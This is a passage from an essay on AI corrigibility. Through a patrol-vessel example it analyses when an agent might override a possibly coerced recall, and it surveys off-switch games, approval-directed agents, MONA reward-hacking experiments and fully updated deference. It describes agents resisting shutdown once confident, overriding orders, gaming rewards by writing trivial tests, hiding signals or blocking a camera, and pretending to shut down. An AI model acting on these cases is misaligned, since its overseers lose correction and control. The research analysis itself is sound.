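| Coercers intervene only when staying is worth +10 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| A coerced recall carries no information, but obeying it prevents a harm of 2 | 20 | 2 | 91% |
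| The commander refuses half of all threats when the patrol is valuable | 20 | 0 | Overriding never pays |

The vessel will rarely know which row applies, because it can't observe how the captor chose his target or how hard the commander resisted him. It also needs to know whom it is acting for. If it acts for the commander, it should weigh the harm to her family as she would. If it acts for the navy as a whole, the navy might give that harm less weight, or might hold that no officer may trade a patrol for her own family's safety. So even an agent that has correctly identified a threat needs further facts before it can say that overriding the order would do any good, and the commander probably knows more of them than it does.

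### When the agent knows something its principal does not

The example has so far assumed that the commander knows what the patrol is worth. But she is ashore and the vessel is in the strait, so it may have newer information than she does about what is happening there. This is the main limit on the off-switch argument. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a human and an AI have different observations, the AI should sometimes act without letting the human stop it, even if the human is perfectly rational and the AI shares her goals.

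Their main example is about deleting files. A human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The value of running the code depends on both facts:

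| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks first, a human with version 1.0 refuses, because she might gain 3 but might lose 5, and a human with version 2.0 agrees. The expected value of always asking is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A human with version 1.0 then gets the benefit of legacy code she would otherwise have refused. Nothing changes for a human with version 2.0, who would have agreed anyway. The expected value rises to 7/4, and no other policy does as well.

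Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without lowering the expected value if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows. If the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, the effect of information is hard to predict, and giving the human more of it can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best policy has the assistant ask every time, for an expected value of 1. If she sees the full number, the best policy has the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the expected value rises to 4/3.

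On this reasoning, the vessel might have a case for staying if it can see armed boats approaching and its commander cannot. But the assistant in the file example never disobeys an order to stop, because it acts before the human has said anything, under a division of labour that suits them both. Garber and colleagues also show that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is again a best policy in which it always defers. A vessel with a good radio link should therefore report the boats and let the commander decide. A poor link makes the choice harder, because in some games letting the assistant send just one more kind of message changes its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring.

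The vessel has a weaker case for disobeying if it suspects its commander is under threat than if it has sighted armed boats. The commander already knows whether anyone has threatened her, so the vessel has no private information on that point. But she may not be free to act on what she knows. Garber and colleagues consider only a single round and assume a rational human who shares the AI's goals and for whom responding has no downside, so their results do not cover a human whose response a captor controls. They also caution that a policy that maximises the payoff in their game may not be desirable, because the payoff may leave out part of what the human cares about.

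*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites this game as a reason for concern wherever an AI is more capable than the people overseeing it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds on the game by adding a penalty tied to whether the off switch still works. The switch works if the assistant ends up off when it waits and the human tells it to stop. The penalty gives the assistant a reason to keep the switch working even where its private information favours acting alone.

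Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows that being able to send a warning may not be enough to prevent harm. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grab from a high shelf when its sensors detect that the bracket has partly collapsed. Its human operator can't see this, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the grab is dangerous, in which case it is worth −840 to her, and a 70% chance that it is safe and worth +430. She therefore expects a gain of 49 and would let the robot proceed. Asking for a review carries a penalty of 100, and she will approve the grab anyway if she does not treat the request as evidence of danger. The robot then has no reason to ask, so it goes ahead and will probably bring down the stack.

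If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator stops it as soon as it asks. Tong suggests designing the interface so that requests are credible, or rare enough to be informative. By the same reasoning, if a patrol vessel questions every order, its commander will learn to ignore its questions. But a threatened commander may believe the vessel's report and still be unable to withdraw the recall. The report can then change the outcome only if it also reaches another officer with the authority to withdraw it.

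## Deferring while unsure what the principal wants: act-based and approval-directed agents

An agent in the off-switch game obeys because its principal's choice is informative, so it loses its reason to obey once it decides that a captor dictated that choice. In *Corrigibility* (2017), a blog post with the same title as the paper by Soares and colleagues, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes an agent that obeys for a different reason. When its overseer presses the off button, this agent switches off because she prefers that it do so. The press does not have to give the agent new evidence, and the designers do not have to balance its rewards to make it indifferent to shutdown.

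The overseer is the person whose judgement the agent follows, which for the patrol vessel is its commander. Christiano first proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. His later post *Abstract approval-direction* formalises this as choosing the action *a* that maximises *V*(*a*), the extent to which the operator would consider that action good "upon reflection".

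Act-based agents are a broader class than approval-directed agents. They serve the overseer's short-term preferences about what they do next, not a long-term goal. The class also includes agents that do whatever she would tell them to do and agents that learn her immediate aims, such as docking without scraping the quay. The boundary is a matter of degree. A commander has preferences about the vessel's next turn, who watches the strait tonight and the safety of the coast in ten years, and an act-based agent serves the shorter-term ones.

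### One decision, step by step

Suppose the recall has arrived and the vessel puts the chance that someone is threatening its commander at 90%. An agent that maximises an inferred goal would decide as follows:

1. It infers from her past orders what she ultimately wants, such as a well-watched strait and an undamaged vessel.
2. It predicts what will happen if it returns to port and what will happen if it stays.
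3. It scores those outcomes against the inferred goal. On the earlier figures, returning is worth 0 and staying is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6.
4. It stays.

An approval-directed agent would start from the same two actions but score them differently:

1. It frames each action as a proposal to the commander. One is "return to port as ordered". The other is "keep patrolling despite your recall, because you may be under threat".
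2. It predicts how she would rate each proposal if she had time to think about it. It might expect 0.9 out of 1 for returning and 0.1 for staying.
3. It returns to port.
4. It repeats the process for the next choice, such as which route to take.

The second agent may still predict consequences, because they affect the commander's rating. But it never uses its own score for the outcome to overrule the rating it expects from her.

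Approval direction limits what an agent can achieve. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano accepts that such an agent acts only on what looks good to both it and its overseer, but he expects it to keep most of the benefits of a goal-directed agent while being easier to specify and more tolerant of errors.

It also matters when the overseer evaluates a plan. An agent that only wanted high ratings could get them by deceiving or brainwashing the person who gives them. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains that an approval-directed agent avoids this because its plan is evaluated by the overseer as she is now. She would give "brainwash the overseer" a low rating, even if she would be pleased with it after being brainwashed. Byrnes compares this to a man, Alex,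 who admires an honest friend called Hugh. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest, but when Alex imagines Hugh's reaction while making the plan, Hugh is appalled, and this counts against the plan.

### Why a rough model of the overseer may be enough

Christiano's main argument for these designs is that they tolerate mistakes about what people want. He argues that even without an accurate model of human preferences, an agent can predict that people want a robot to turn off when they press its off button and don't want it to lie to them. If the agent is considering an action because it would mislead the overseer, it should easily predict that she would object.

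An agent that accepts correction only as a means to its overseer's long-term goals has less room for error. Christiano argues that even a slight difference between its values and hers could make them adversaries. The same could happen with an agent that infers her values, if its conclusion differs slightly from the one she would reach on reflection. He thinks this quite likely, because the agent's model of her will inevitably leave out or misstate something that matters.

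Suppose the patrol vessel's designers forgot to include mines in its model of the strait. A goal-maximising agent values staying at +10 in every case, so it will ignore a recall that the commander sent because of a minefield. An approval-directed agent with the same gap can't explain the recall either, but it can predict that the commander would give "ignore my recall" a low rating, so it returns.

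Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, objected that this prediction seems easy only to humans. Christiano replied that working out whether a described plan would mislead someone is objectively simple compared with devising the deception. He also expects agents to predict the overseer better as they become more capable, so designers would see any failure long before it became dangerous. But he limits the argument mostly to situations like those in the agent's training, and treats the predictor's reliability elsewhere as a separate problem.

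That limit matters for coerced orders. It is easy to predict that a commander wants her off button to work, but much harder to predict whether she wants it to work while a captor is forcing her to press it, and commanders might well disagree about that. Stuart Armstrong, another author of the 2015 paper, argues in *The limits of corrigibility* that outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires solving the problem of what humans value. A recall from a commander under threat is probably not one of those simple examples. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to expect the vessel to obey ordinary recalls, but a weaker reason to expect it to respond well to a coerced one.

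### The basin of attraction

Christiano also claims that most agents would want any successor they build to share their own preferences, so if an agent started with a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences, the distortion would persist or get worse. He argues that a corrigible agent would instead want its successor to share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows them only approximately, it knows that she would like the approximation to improve.

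Suppose the vessel thinks its commander wants hourly reports when she actually wants them once a day. If hourly reporting is a fixed goal, the vessel will try to preserve it in the next version of its software, but if the vessel is trying to do what she prefers, it will welcome the correction and want the next version to include it. Christiano concludes that many different starting points lead to the same good result. He calls this set of starting points a broad basin of attraction, and designers need only build an agent that starts somewhere inside it. He argues that small mistakes in later development would then do little harm, though he concedes that this picture is simplified and that some small changes to an agent's mind would still lead it away from the good result.

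The claim assumes that the agent accepts a correction as the overseer's own. An agent that wrongly believes its overseer is under threat may dismiss her correction as coerced too, and then the correction can't fix its mistake.

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen argues that the basin will not protect developers from the errors that matter most. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of ship only on a lake, but must promise their customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake trials reveal leaks and drag, which the builders can fix, but not how the hull will behave in a storm, so the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen thinks AI developers lack such a theory. They can train a model until it stops misbehaving in tests, but they can't tell whether they have removed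 the cause or only taught it to pass. Once they have fixed every visible fault, tests can't show them what else to fix.

Some of the faults Gillen describes could affect an agent that seeks the approval of an imagined overseer:

- The imagined overseer may not become more detailed as the agent grows more intelligent, so the agent can easily win arguments against her.
- The agent may consult her only when it thinks she knows more than it does, and so eventually stop consulting her.
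- The agent may imagine her so precisely that it knows her blind spots, and choose actions whose faults she would miss.

An agent with the second fault could obey every recall in harbour trials and then disobey one at sea, because it has concluded that a frightened commander is no longer worth consulting. Trials would rarely expose this, since few would include a convincing threat to the commander.

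Gillen accepts that fixing each fault developers find improves the odds a little. But he thinks the gains soon run out, and that corrigibility developed by trial and error will almost certainly fail once conditions change enough. He bases this estimate on his own attempts to imagine undetected faults, and admits this method could exaggerate the danger. His argument is more convincing as a reason to doubt test results than as a measure of the risk.

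Evan Hubinger argues in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019) that an overseer who wants a guarantee that an agent is corrigible must inspect its internal workings, because nobody can test it on every possible input. Hubinger knew of no definition of act-based corrigibility precise enough to guide that inspection.

### Whose approval counts

In the example above, the approval-directed vessel went home because it predicted the ratings the commander would give as she is now. Christiano's formula does not require it to use those ratings. *Abstract approval-direction* notes that a formal definition of *V* must define both "the operator" and "upon reflection", and both are hard to define when the commander is under threat.

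| Whose rating the agent predicts | What it has to work out | What it does about the recall |
|---|---|---|
| The commander's now, under any threat there may be | What rating she would send | Returns to port |
| The same commander's, if nobody were threatening her | Whether someone is threatening her, and what she would otherwise want | Stays if it is sure enough of the threat |
| The commander's after later reflection | How she would reflect, and from what starting point | Depends on its prediction |

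An agent that predicts the commander's present rating doesn't need to decide whether she is under threat. If she is free, she ordered the return because she prefers it. If a captor is threatening her, he will make sure that any rating she sends also favours the return. This holds only if the agent predicts the rating she would send, since her private opinion might be different.

But the captor also controls everything else she approves of. He can make her approve handing the sensor records to an unknown boat, or approve a new overseer he has chosen. Byrnes's safeguard does not help, because it relies on consulting the overseer before anyone has manipulated her, and the captor already has. The vessel could instead use her judgement from that morning, before any threat, but it would then disregard every later order to return, including one she gave because of a minefield.

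If the agent predicts how the commander would rate its actions without the threat, it has to estimate *k*, the probability that she is under threat. Its decision then also depends on how she uses the rating scale. Suppose she would give 1 to the better action and 0 to the other. A free commander recalls the vessel only when staying is harmful. If a captor dictated the recall, there is still an 80% chance that staying is the better action, as in the earlier example. The expected rating for staying is therefore 0.8*k*, and for returning it is 1 − 0.8*k*. The agent stays if

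0.8*k* > 1 − 0.8*k*, or *k* > 62.5%.

If her ratings reflected how much is at stake, the threshold would return to 5/6, about 83%. Ratings of 1 and 0 lower it because they give a loss of 20 the same weight as a gain of 10. Christiano illustrates the problem with an agent deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. If the overseer knows whether the bridge is sound and always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, however terrible a collapse would be.

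"If nobody were threatening her" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the commander's family is safe or only that she can speak freely. She might want the vessel to stay if her family were safe, but to come home if they were still in danger. The agent should usually predict what she would want if she could speak freely while her family was still in danger, because that danger is real.

It is even less clear what she would judge after reflection. She might be glad that the vessel came home and her family survived, or she might wish that it had stayed. She might also decide that a vessel should always obey a recall, because she does not trust it to recognise a threat. Only the third prediction would let the agent obey without first judging whether she is under threat. Her judgement also depends on how long she reflects and in what setting. Christiano worries that very long reflection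 could change a person's priorities, and he prefers something like a few hours' thought at a desk under normal conditions. But normal conditions presumably exclude a captor, so the agent must again work out what she would want without him.

This version is closest to what Christiano means. In an exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai, he clarified that by "preferences" he usually means preferences-on-reflection, even when he writes about short-term ones. "Short-term" describes what the preferences are about, such as staying in control over the near future, not how long the person has thought about them. Even "remaining in control" means what the person would count as control on reflection, and a commander reading out a captor's words would probably not count that as control.

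Wei Dai noticed that an act-based agent will resist its user's attempt to shut it down if it believes, correctly or not, that she would on reflection want it to keep running. Such an agent would not be corrigible in the sense that Soares and colleagues gave the word. Christiano agreed that whether an act-based agent is corrigible depends on what people prefer on reflection. He added that designers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness, even where people would on reflection prefer something else. Enforced corrigibility is essential for a vessel with doubts about its commander, because an act-based agent could otherwise override her recall and describe the decision as respect for her real preferences.

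Wei Dai also raises broader doubts in comments on Hubinger's post. He asks for a definition of short-term preferences, a verifiable way for an AI to learn them separately from long-term ones, and an explanation of why serving a person's own understanding of them would be safe enough. People may fail to recognise a valuable resource, or may lose control without noticing because an argument has changed their minds. In his exchange with Christiano, he adds that an agent could learn that its user wants it to be corrigible and still mispredict what she would conclude on reflection, for example because it misjudges her current state of mind. A vessel that mistakes its commander's tiredness for fear would make this error.

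Christiano's *In defense of maximization* proposes that an overseer use slightly weaker AI systems to look for flaws in the approval process before she evaluates any action. He considers this especially important for flaws that would compromise the process immediately and irreversibly. One such flaw is relying on a single person's approval, since that person can be threatened. A commander could not fix this after her capture, but a navy that found the flaw in advance could require a second officer's approval.

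### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a similar training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cite Christiano's 2014 proposal as having a similar conceptual aim. The method applies to reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries actions and learns from rewards. It addresses reward hacking, in which the AI earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want.

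Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to the highest total reward, including rewards from later steps. An AI can therefore learn to do something at step one that makes cheating possible at step two. MONA rewards each action only for

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The AI can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the AI then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for instance by making a human rater think the action will turn out well.

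They compared the two methods in three tests:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that even bad code could pass. Under MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Judging loans.** A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Under MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality.
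- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ended the task when it saw a box go in. With a long planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

The result depended on where the approval came from. In another version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The hidden signals returned, because summaries that leaked nationality led to better decisions and so earned more approval. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on how it turns out.

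MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, and it may stop an AI from learning excellent strategies that no human would have approved. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct cheating. That judgement may now be out of date. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that models have progressed from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and coordinated autonomous cyberattacks, although the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

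Approval is also harder to supply outside the laboratory. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to the box-pushing test. In the data released with the original work, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and succeeded in 99.9%, but its approval came from a perfect source. Heath replaced that source with simple models trained to predict whether an action was part of intended behaviour or cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

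For the patrol vessel, MONA would be most useful against schemes that take several steps. If ordinary training rewarded time on station, the vessel might learn to send slanted reports on Monday so that nobody recalled it on Thursday. Under MONA, Monday's report would earn only the rating an overseer gave the report itself. But overriding a recall is a single step, so MONA would discourage it only if the overseers rated it low. The overseers would be trainers ashore, working before any captor was involved, and the vessel would learn their view of how to respond to a suspected threat. If they approved of overriding whenever the commander later proved to have been under threat, they would again be rewarding outcomes, and the vessel would learn to gamble on its suspicions.

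## Whether deference survives once the agent is confident

In the off-switch game, an agent has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain of what the human wants. A vessel that has served the same commander for months may become almost certain of her preferences, which leaves it little reason to obey her.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty may fail to produce deference even earlier. Suppose designers make an AI unsure of its own goal and tell it that people know more about that goal than it does. The AI then seems to have good reason to let them shut it down, since they will pursue the goal better without it. But it can do better still by studying those people until it knows what they know, then acting for itself. Once it has "fully updated" on the evidence, it has no reason to defer. An AI that foresees this also has a reason to avoid shutdown now,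 because it can't learn while it is off.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes this as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. Russell's group favours assistance games, in which an AI tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn.

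### Three possible goals

In Arbital's example, an AI gives each of three possible goals, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃, a probability of one third. No single outcome scores well on all three. The AI also believes that people know which goal is correct and would pursue something close to it. It begins to favour *U*₁ and acts on it, but then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that *U*₁ is wrong, which leaves *U*₂ and *U*₃ at 50% each.

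For the patrol vessel, *U*₁ might be to record every passing ship, *U*₂ to keep its own presence secret, and *U*₃ to save its engine for a later mission. The vessel learns from the recall that *U*₁ is wrong. Arbital compares the options with an inequality and gives no scores, so the scores in the table are only illustrative, with 10 as the best possible result.

| Option | Score if *U*₂ is correct | Score if *U*₃ is correct | Expected score |
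|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with *U*₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to *U*₂ | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Switch to *U*₃ | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Compromise between *U*₂ and *U*₃ | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shut down and let people pursue the goal | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which goal is correct, then pursue it | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without the last option, the agent would shut down even though it considers people less capable than itself, because they know which goal to pursue and it doesn't. Arbital's inequality expresses the same comparison, with the agent deferring if the people's expected score is higher than that of its own best compromise.

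The last option reverses the decision. The agent loses a point for the time it spends learning, but still expects 9. It doesn't need to be sure of learning the correct goal. If it identifies that goal with probability *q*, and otherwise pursues the wrong one and scores 0, it will resist shutdown when 9*q* > 7, or when *q* is above about 78%.

Deference can also fail without this option if the AI's possible goals are easy to combine. In an example from Arbital, an AI is unsure whether it should make paperclips or staples. Filling half the universe with each would probably score higher, on average across the two goals, than anything people would do after shutting the AI down.

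One possible remedy is to make the AI believe that it cannot learn which goal is correct. But the AI defers only because it thinks people act on the correct goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. If nothing it could observe would tell it which goal is correct, it will average over the goals that remain possible and pursue that average as if it were a fixed goal. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI will be only as corrigible as one that had its final goal from the start.

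The agent's doubt would be more robust if it believed that its reasoning about its goal will go wrong even after it has taken people's objections into account. Arbital compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Some decision theories can represent the man's situation, but Arbital leaves open whether any of them could produce an agent that accepts shutdown.

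### How confidence turns a recall into evidence of coercion

If an agent is sure what its commander wants and she orders something else, it has to explain the difference, and coercion is one explanation. Suppose the vessel thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance on any day that someone is threatening its commander, and that this person would certainly make her recall it. If she is free, she recalls it only when the patrol has become harmful. The less likely the vessel thought such harm was, the more strongly a recall suggests coercion.

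| Chance that a free commander would recall the vessel that day | Probability of coercion after a recall |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

The vessel in the last row has heard no strain in her voice and no threatening radio traffic. It is 91% sure of a threat only because it was so confident in its patrol. Using the earlier values, staying is worth almost +10 if the recall is coerced and −20 if it is not, so the vessel will override a recall when it is more than about 2/3 sure of coercion. It will therefore override any recall that it had thought less likely than 1 in 2,000.

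This calculation is correct if the vessel's confidence is justified. But if its designers left minefields out of its model, 1 in 10,000 is far too low, and the vessel will mistake a sensible recall for a captor's order.

### Replies from defenders of assistance games

Ivan Vendrov argues that fully updated deference is not a strong objection to assistance games, because the AI in Arbital's example never considers people's true goal as a possibility. Astral Codex Ten caricatures such an AI as planning to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and being unsure only about the colour. However much it learns about people's taste in colours, it will never reconsider making paperclips. Vendrov thinks any defender of assistance games would insist that the AI start by giving people's true goal at least some probability.

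Suppose an AI has the goal people want it to have, but resists shutdown because it expects to serve that goal better than they would. Vendrov argues that if the AI is right, shutting it down would be a loss by people's own standards. If it is wrong, it has made a mistake, and he expects more capable systems to make fewer mistakes. He admits that a very capable AI could still have false beliefs, and that developers might select for effective action over accurate belief. Another objection is that what an AI counts as a mistake depends partly on the goals its designers gave it. An AI that has learned the wrong goal may reason perfectly and never discover the error.

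Arbital agrees with Vendrov that if designers knew how to write a starting belief that reliably led an AI to human values, they could let it improve itself at any speed and would not need it to be corrigible. The two disagree about whether anyone can write such a belief.

Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, thinks the hard part is that uncertainty alone does not keep an agent corrigible once it has taken in all the evidence. Designers therefore still need a learning procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers doubt they can find one and hope that corrigibility will protect people from the consequences. Christiano considers the problem of fully updated deference a good argument that uncertainty cannot provide that protection. He reports that Russell also thinks the problem may be hard in the limit, but hopes that cognitive science can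 keep pace with AI, so that the best available account of human values is always good enough. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a brief stopgap.

Other defenders of assistance games see nothing wrong with an agent that eventually stops deferring. One compares such an agent to the parents of a toddler who angrily wishes them dead. Even parents who cared only about what the child wanted would not grant the wish. This argument is most persuasive when an order is coerced, since a commander reading out a captor's words may want the order carried out even less than the toddler wants the wish granted. But it applies only to an agent that has learned its principal's values. An agent that has learned slightly different values will be just as confident. Neither agent can tell from its confidence which one it is, so any rule that lets the first stop deferring will also let the second.

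### Deference as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wants agents to defer whether or not they are uncertain. He argues that a corrigible agent should not act on what its principal wants unless she directs it to, even if it knows exactly what that is. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training AI models whose one overriding aim is to empower their principal to guide, correct and control them. Such a model would accept shutdown or a change of goal without resisting, and would ask for advice before doing anything irreversible. Wilbin, summarising an interview with Harms, adds that it would have no moral values or harmlessness goals of its own. Harms leaves these out because an agent with other goals has a reason to resist corrections that would interfere with those goals.

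Potham and Harms would test whether the model puts a new directive ahead of earlier instructions that conflict with it. The patrol vessel faces this choice when its commander recalls it. Their sample training text explains why the model should obey even trivial orders. A principal's commands are part of her power to correct the agent, so disobeying even one of them would reduce that power. This applies even to an order to draw cats, which the agent might think has nothing to do with her power to correct it.

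Harms also considers an agent that uses tiny machines to read its principal's innermost desires and then arranges the world to suit them. The principal might get everything she wants, but Harms does not count the agent as corrigible, because it would ignore her order to shut down if it thought it knew better. The patrol vessel would not be corrigible either if it overrode the recall because it was sure what its commander really wanted.

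He tried to make this precise with a measure of power. In his example, a queen called Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time.

- If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, and each of the other foods 15% of the time, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. If her orders came from someone with random tastes, they would be worth 13.3 to her. Her power is the difference, about 31.
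- If the servants always bring what she orders, her power rises to about 57.
- If they ignore her orders and always bring her favourite food because they can read her face, her power is 0.

The last servants get no credit because the measure depends on what servants would do if Alice gave the same order but her face showed someone else's tastes. Obedient servants would still bring the pizza she ordered, but servants who read her face would bring something else.

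Harms later found a serious flaw in the measure, which subtracts the outcomes that people with random values would get when their orders match their own wishes. An agent can therefore raise its score by making those outcomes terrible. Since people's orders usually match their wishes, the agent would have a reason to ruin the world in ordinary use. Harms now advises treating the formula as a cautionary example. He still thinks corrigibility is a more promising target than human values, because people might be able to recover if developers narrowly miss it. But he concedes that improving such an agent step by step will probably be harder than he had suggested.

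### Ranked values and missing preferences

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent five separate values, in descending order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact on its surroundings, and, last, doing its task. Nayebi limits how much the task can be worth and weights the values so that no gain in a lower one can make up for a loss in a higher one.

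Suppose a completed patrol is worth at most 100, and disobeying a stop order carries a penalty of 1,000. If the vessel thinks the order is coerced with probability *k*, overriding it can gain at most 100*k*, which is always less than the penalty because *k* cannot exceed 1. Unlike the agents with thresholds of 2/3 or 5/6, this one will obey however confident it becomes. But it still has to recognise what counts as an order. If its training taught it that words spoken under threat are not really the commander's, whether it obeys would depend on its estimate of *k*.

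The philosopher Elliott Thornley changes the agent's preferences instead. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he looks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even to their own detriment.

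He gets around this by giving the agent preferences only between runs of the same length. The agent can prefer a good ten-day patrol to a bad one, but it has no preference between a ten-day patrol and one that ends on the ninth day. This differs from valuing the two equally, because an agent that did so would prefer the longer run as soon as it carried any small bonus. An agent with no preference still has none after the bonus, so it will not give anything up to change how long it runs.

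In the example of the vessel that considered slanting its reports, an ordinary agent accepted a worse patrol in return for a better chance of a long one. Thornley's agent compares only patrols of the same length. Slanting makes long patrols worse and makes no difference to short ones, so the agent reports honestly. A belief that the commander is under threat would not change this, because it gives the agent no preference for a longer patrol over a shorter one.

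### Obeying orders that really are coerced

An agent that defers however confident it is that an order is coerced will obey some orders that a captor dictated. In the first set of figures for the patrol, overriding a freely given recall does five times as much harm as obeying a coerced one. Avoiding one false alarm therefore offsets the harm of obeying five coerced recalls, or fewer if obeying lets in a raiding party.

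Harms's own examples do not settle what the agent should do. In one, from Potham and Harms's training text, armed men come to the door and ask an agent where its principal is. The agent misleads them without saying anything false, having decided against poisoning them or lying outright. It then tells its principal at once, because the situation was so unusual that it may well have made a mistake. This agent can protect its principal without disobeying her, since she has given no order to help the men.

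Another of his examples is much closer to the recall. An intruder holds a man called Prince at gunpoint and makes him tell his agent, Cora, to shut down at once and without protest, so that the intruder can alter her to serve him instead. Refusing would mean disobeying a direct instruction and might get Prince shot, while obeying would probably give the intruder control of her. Harms is not sure which response is corrigible. He suggests that Cora might shut down, or might pretend to while looking for a chance to gain the upper hand, and he doesn't expect everyone to agree. He thinks a concept can be clear even if some borderline cases are not. This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but it leaves designers without a rule for coerced stop orders. Teaching an agent to pretend to shut down is also dangerous, because an agent that wrongly suspected a threat would deceive a principal who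 was not being coerced.

Harms's idea of power gives reasons both to obey a coerced order and to refuse it. He writes that a person whose actions no longer depend on her values has lost her power. By that standard, a captor disempowers the commander, so a corrigible vessel has a reason to help protect her beforehand, for instance by telling another officer about the radio traffic. Once she has sent the recall, obeying it serves the captor, but refusing it takes away whatever control she has left.

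A manipulated principal presents a similar difficulty. Harms tried to discourage manipulation by penalising an agent if its principal's values differed from what they would have been had the agent done nothing. He acknowledges that this would also stop the agent from defending her against other people's manipulation. If an outsider would otherwise have changed her values, protecting her would count as a change the agent had caused. Measuring the effect only over a short time would help, and might let the agent build her a fortress if she asked for one, but Harms does not consider the problem solved.

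Potham and Harms also rely on safeguards outside the agent's goal. They want to certify principals, audit how principals use their agents, and impose technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Such a limit could stop the vessel from giving its sensor records to an unknown boat, and the agent would not have to judge whether the order was coerced. The limits could hardly ban returning to port, since the commander needs that order in ordinary use.

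Nayebi's ranking has no exception for coerced orders. The lower-ranked values offer some protection, because an agent that avoids large effects on its surroundings has a reason to choose the least damaging way of obeying. Nayebi also considers attackers who alter the agent itself, and proves that no general method can determine whether an altered agent will ever stop being corrigible. A captor who threatens the commander doesn't need to alter the agent, because an agent working as designed will obey the commander's coerced orders.

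Thornley's requirements apply regardless of why someone presses the button, so the agent should shut down even if the person pressing it is under threat. The people who control the button are then responsible for protecting it from captors. His proposal covers only orders that end the agent's run. If the vessel's software switches off on recall and a simple autopilot steers it home, the agent has no reason to resist. But if the agent has to steer the vessel home itself, going home and staying on patrol may be runs of the same length, and the agent can prefer one to the other. It could then refuse to return because it was sure the commander wanted it to stay, even though it would have let her switch it off.

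## Rules and checks fixed in advance, in place of the agent's own belief

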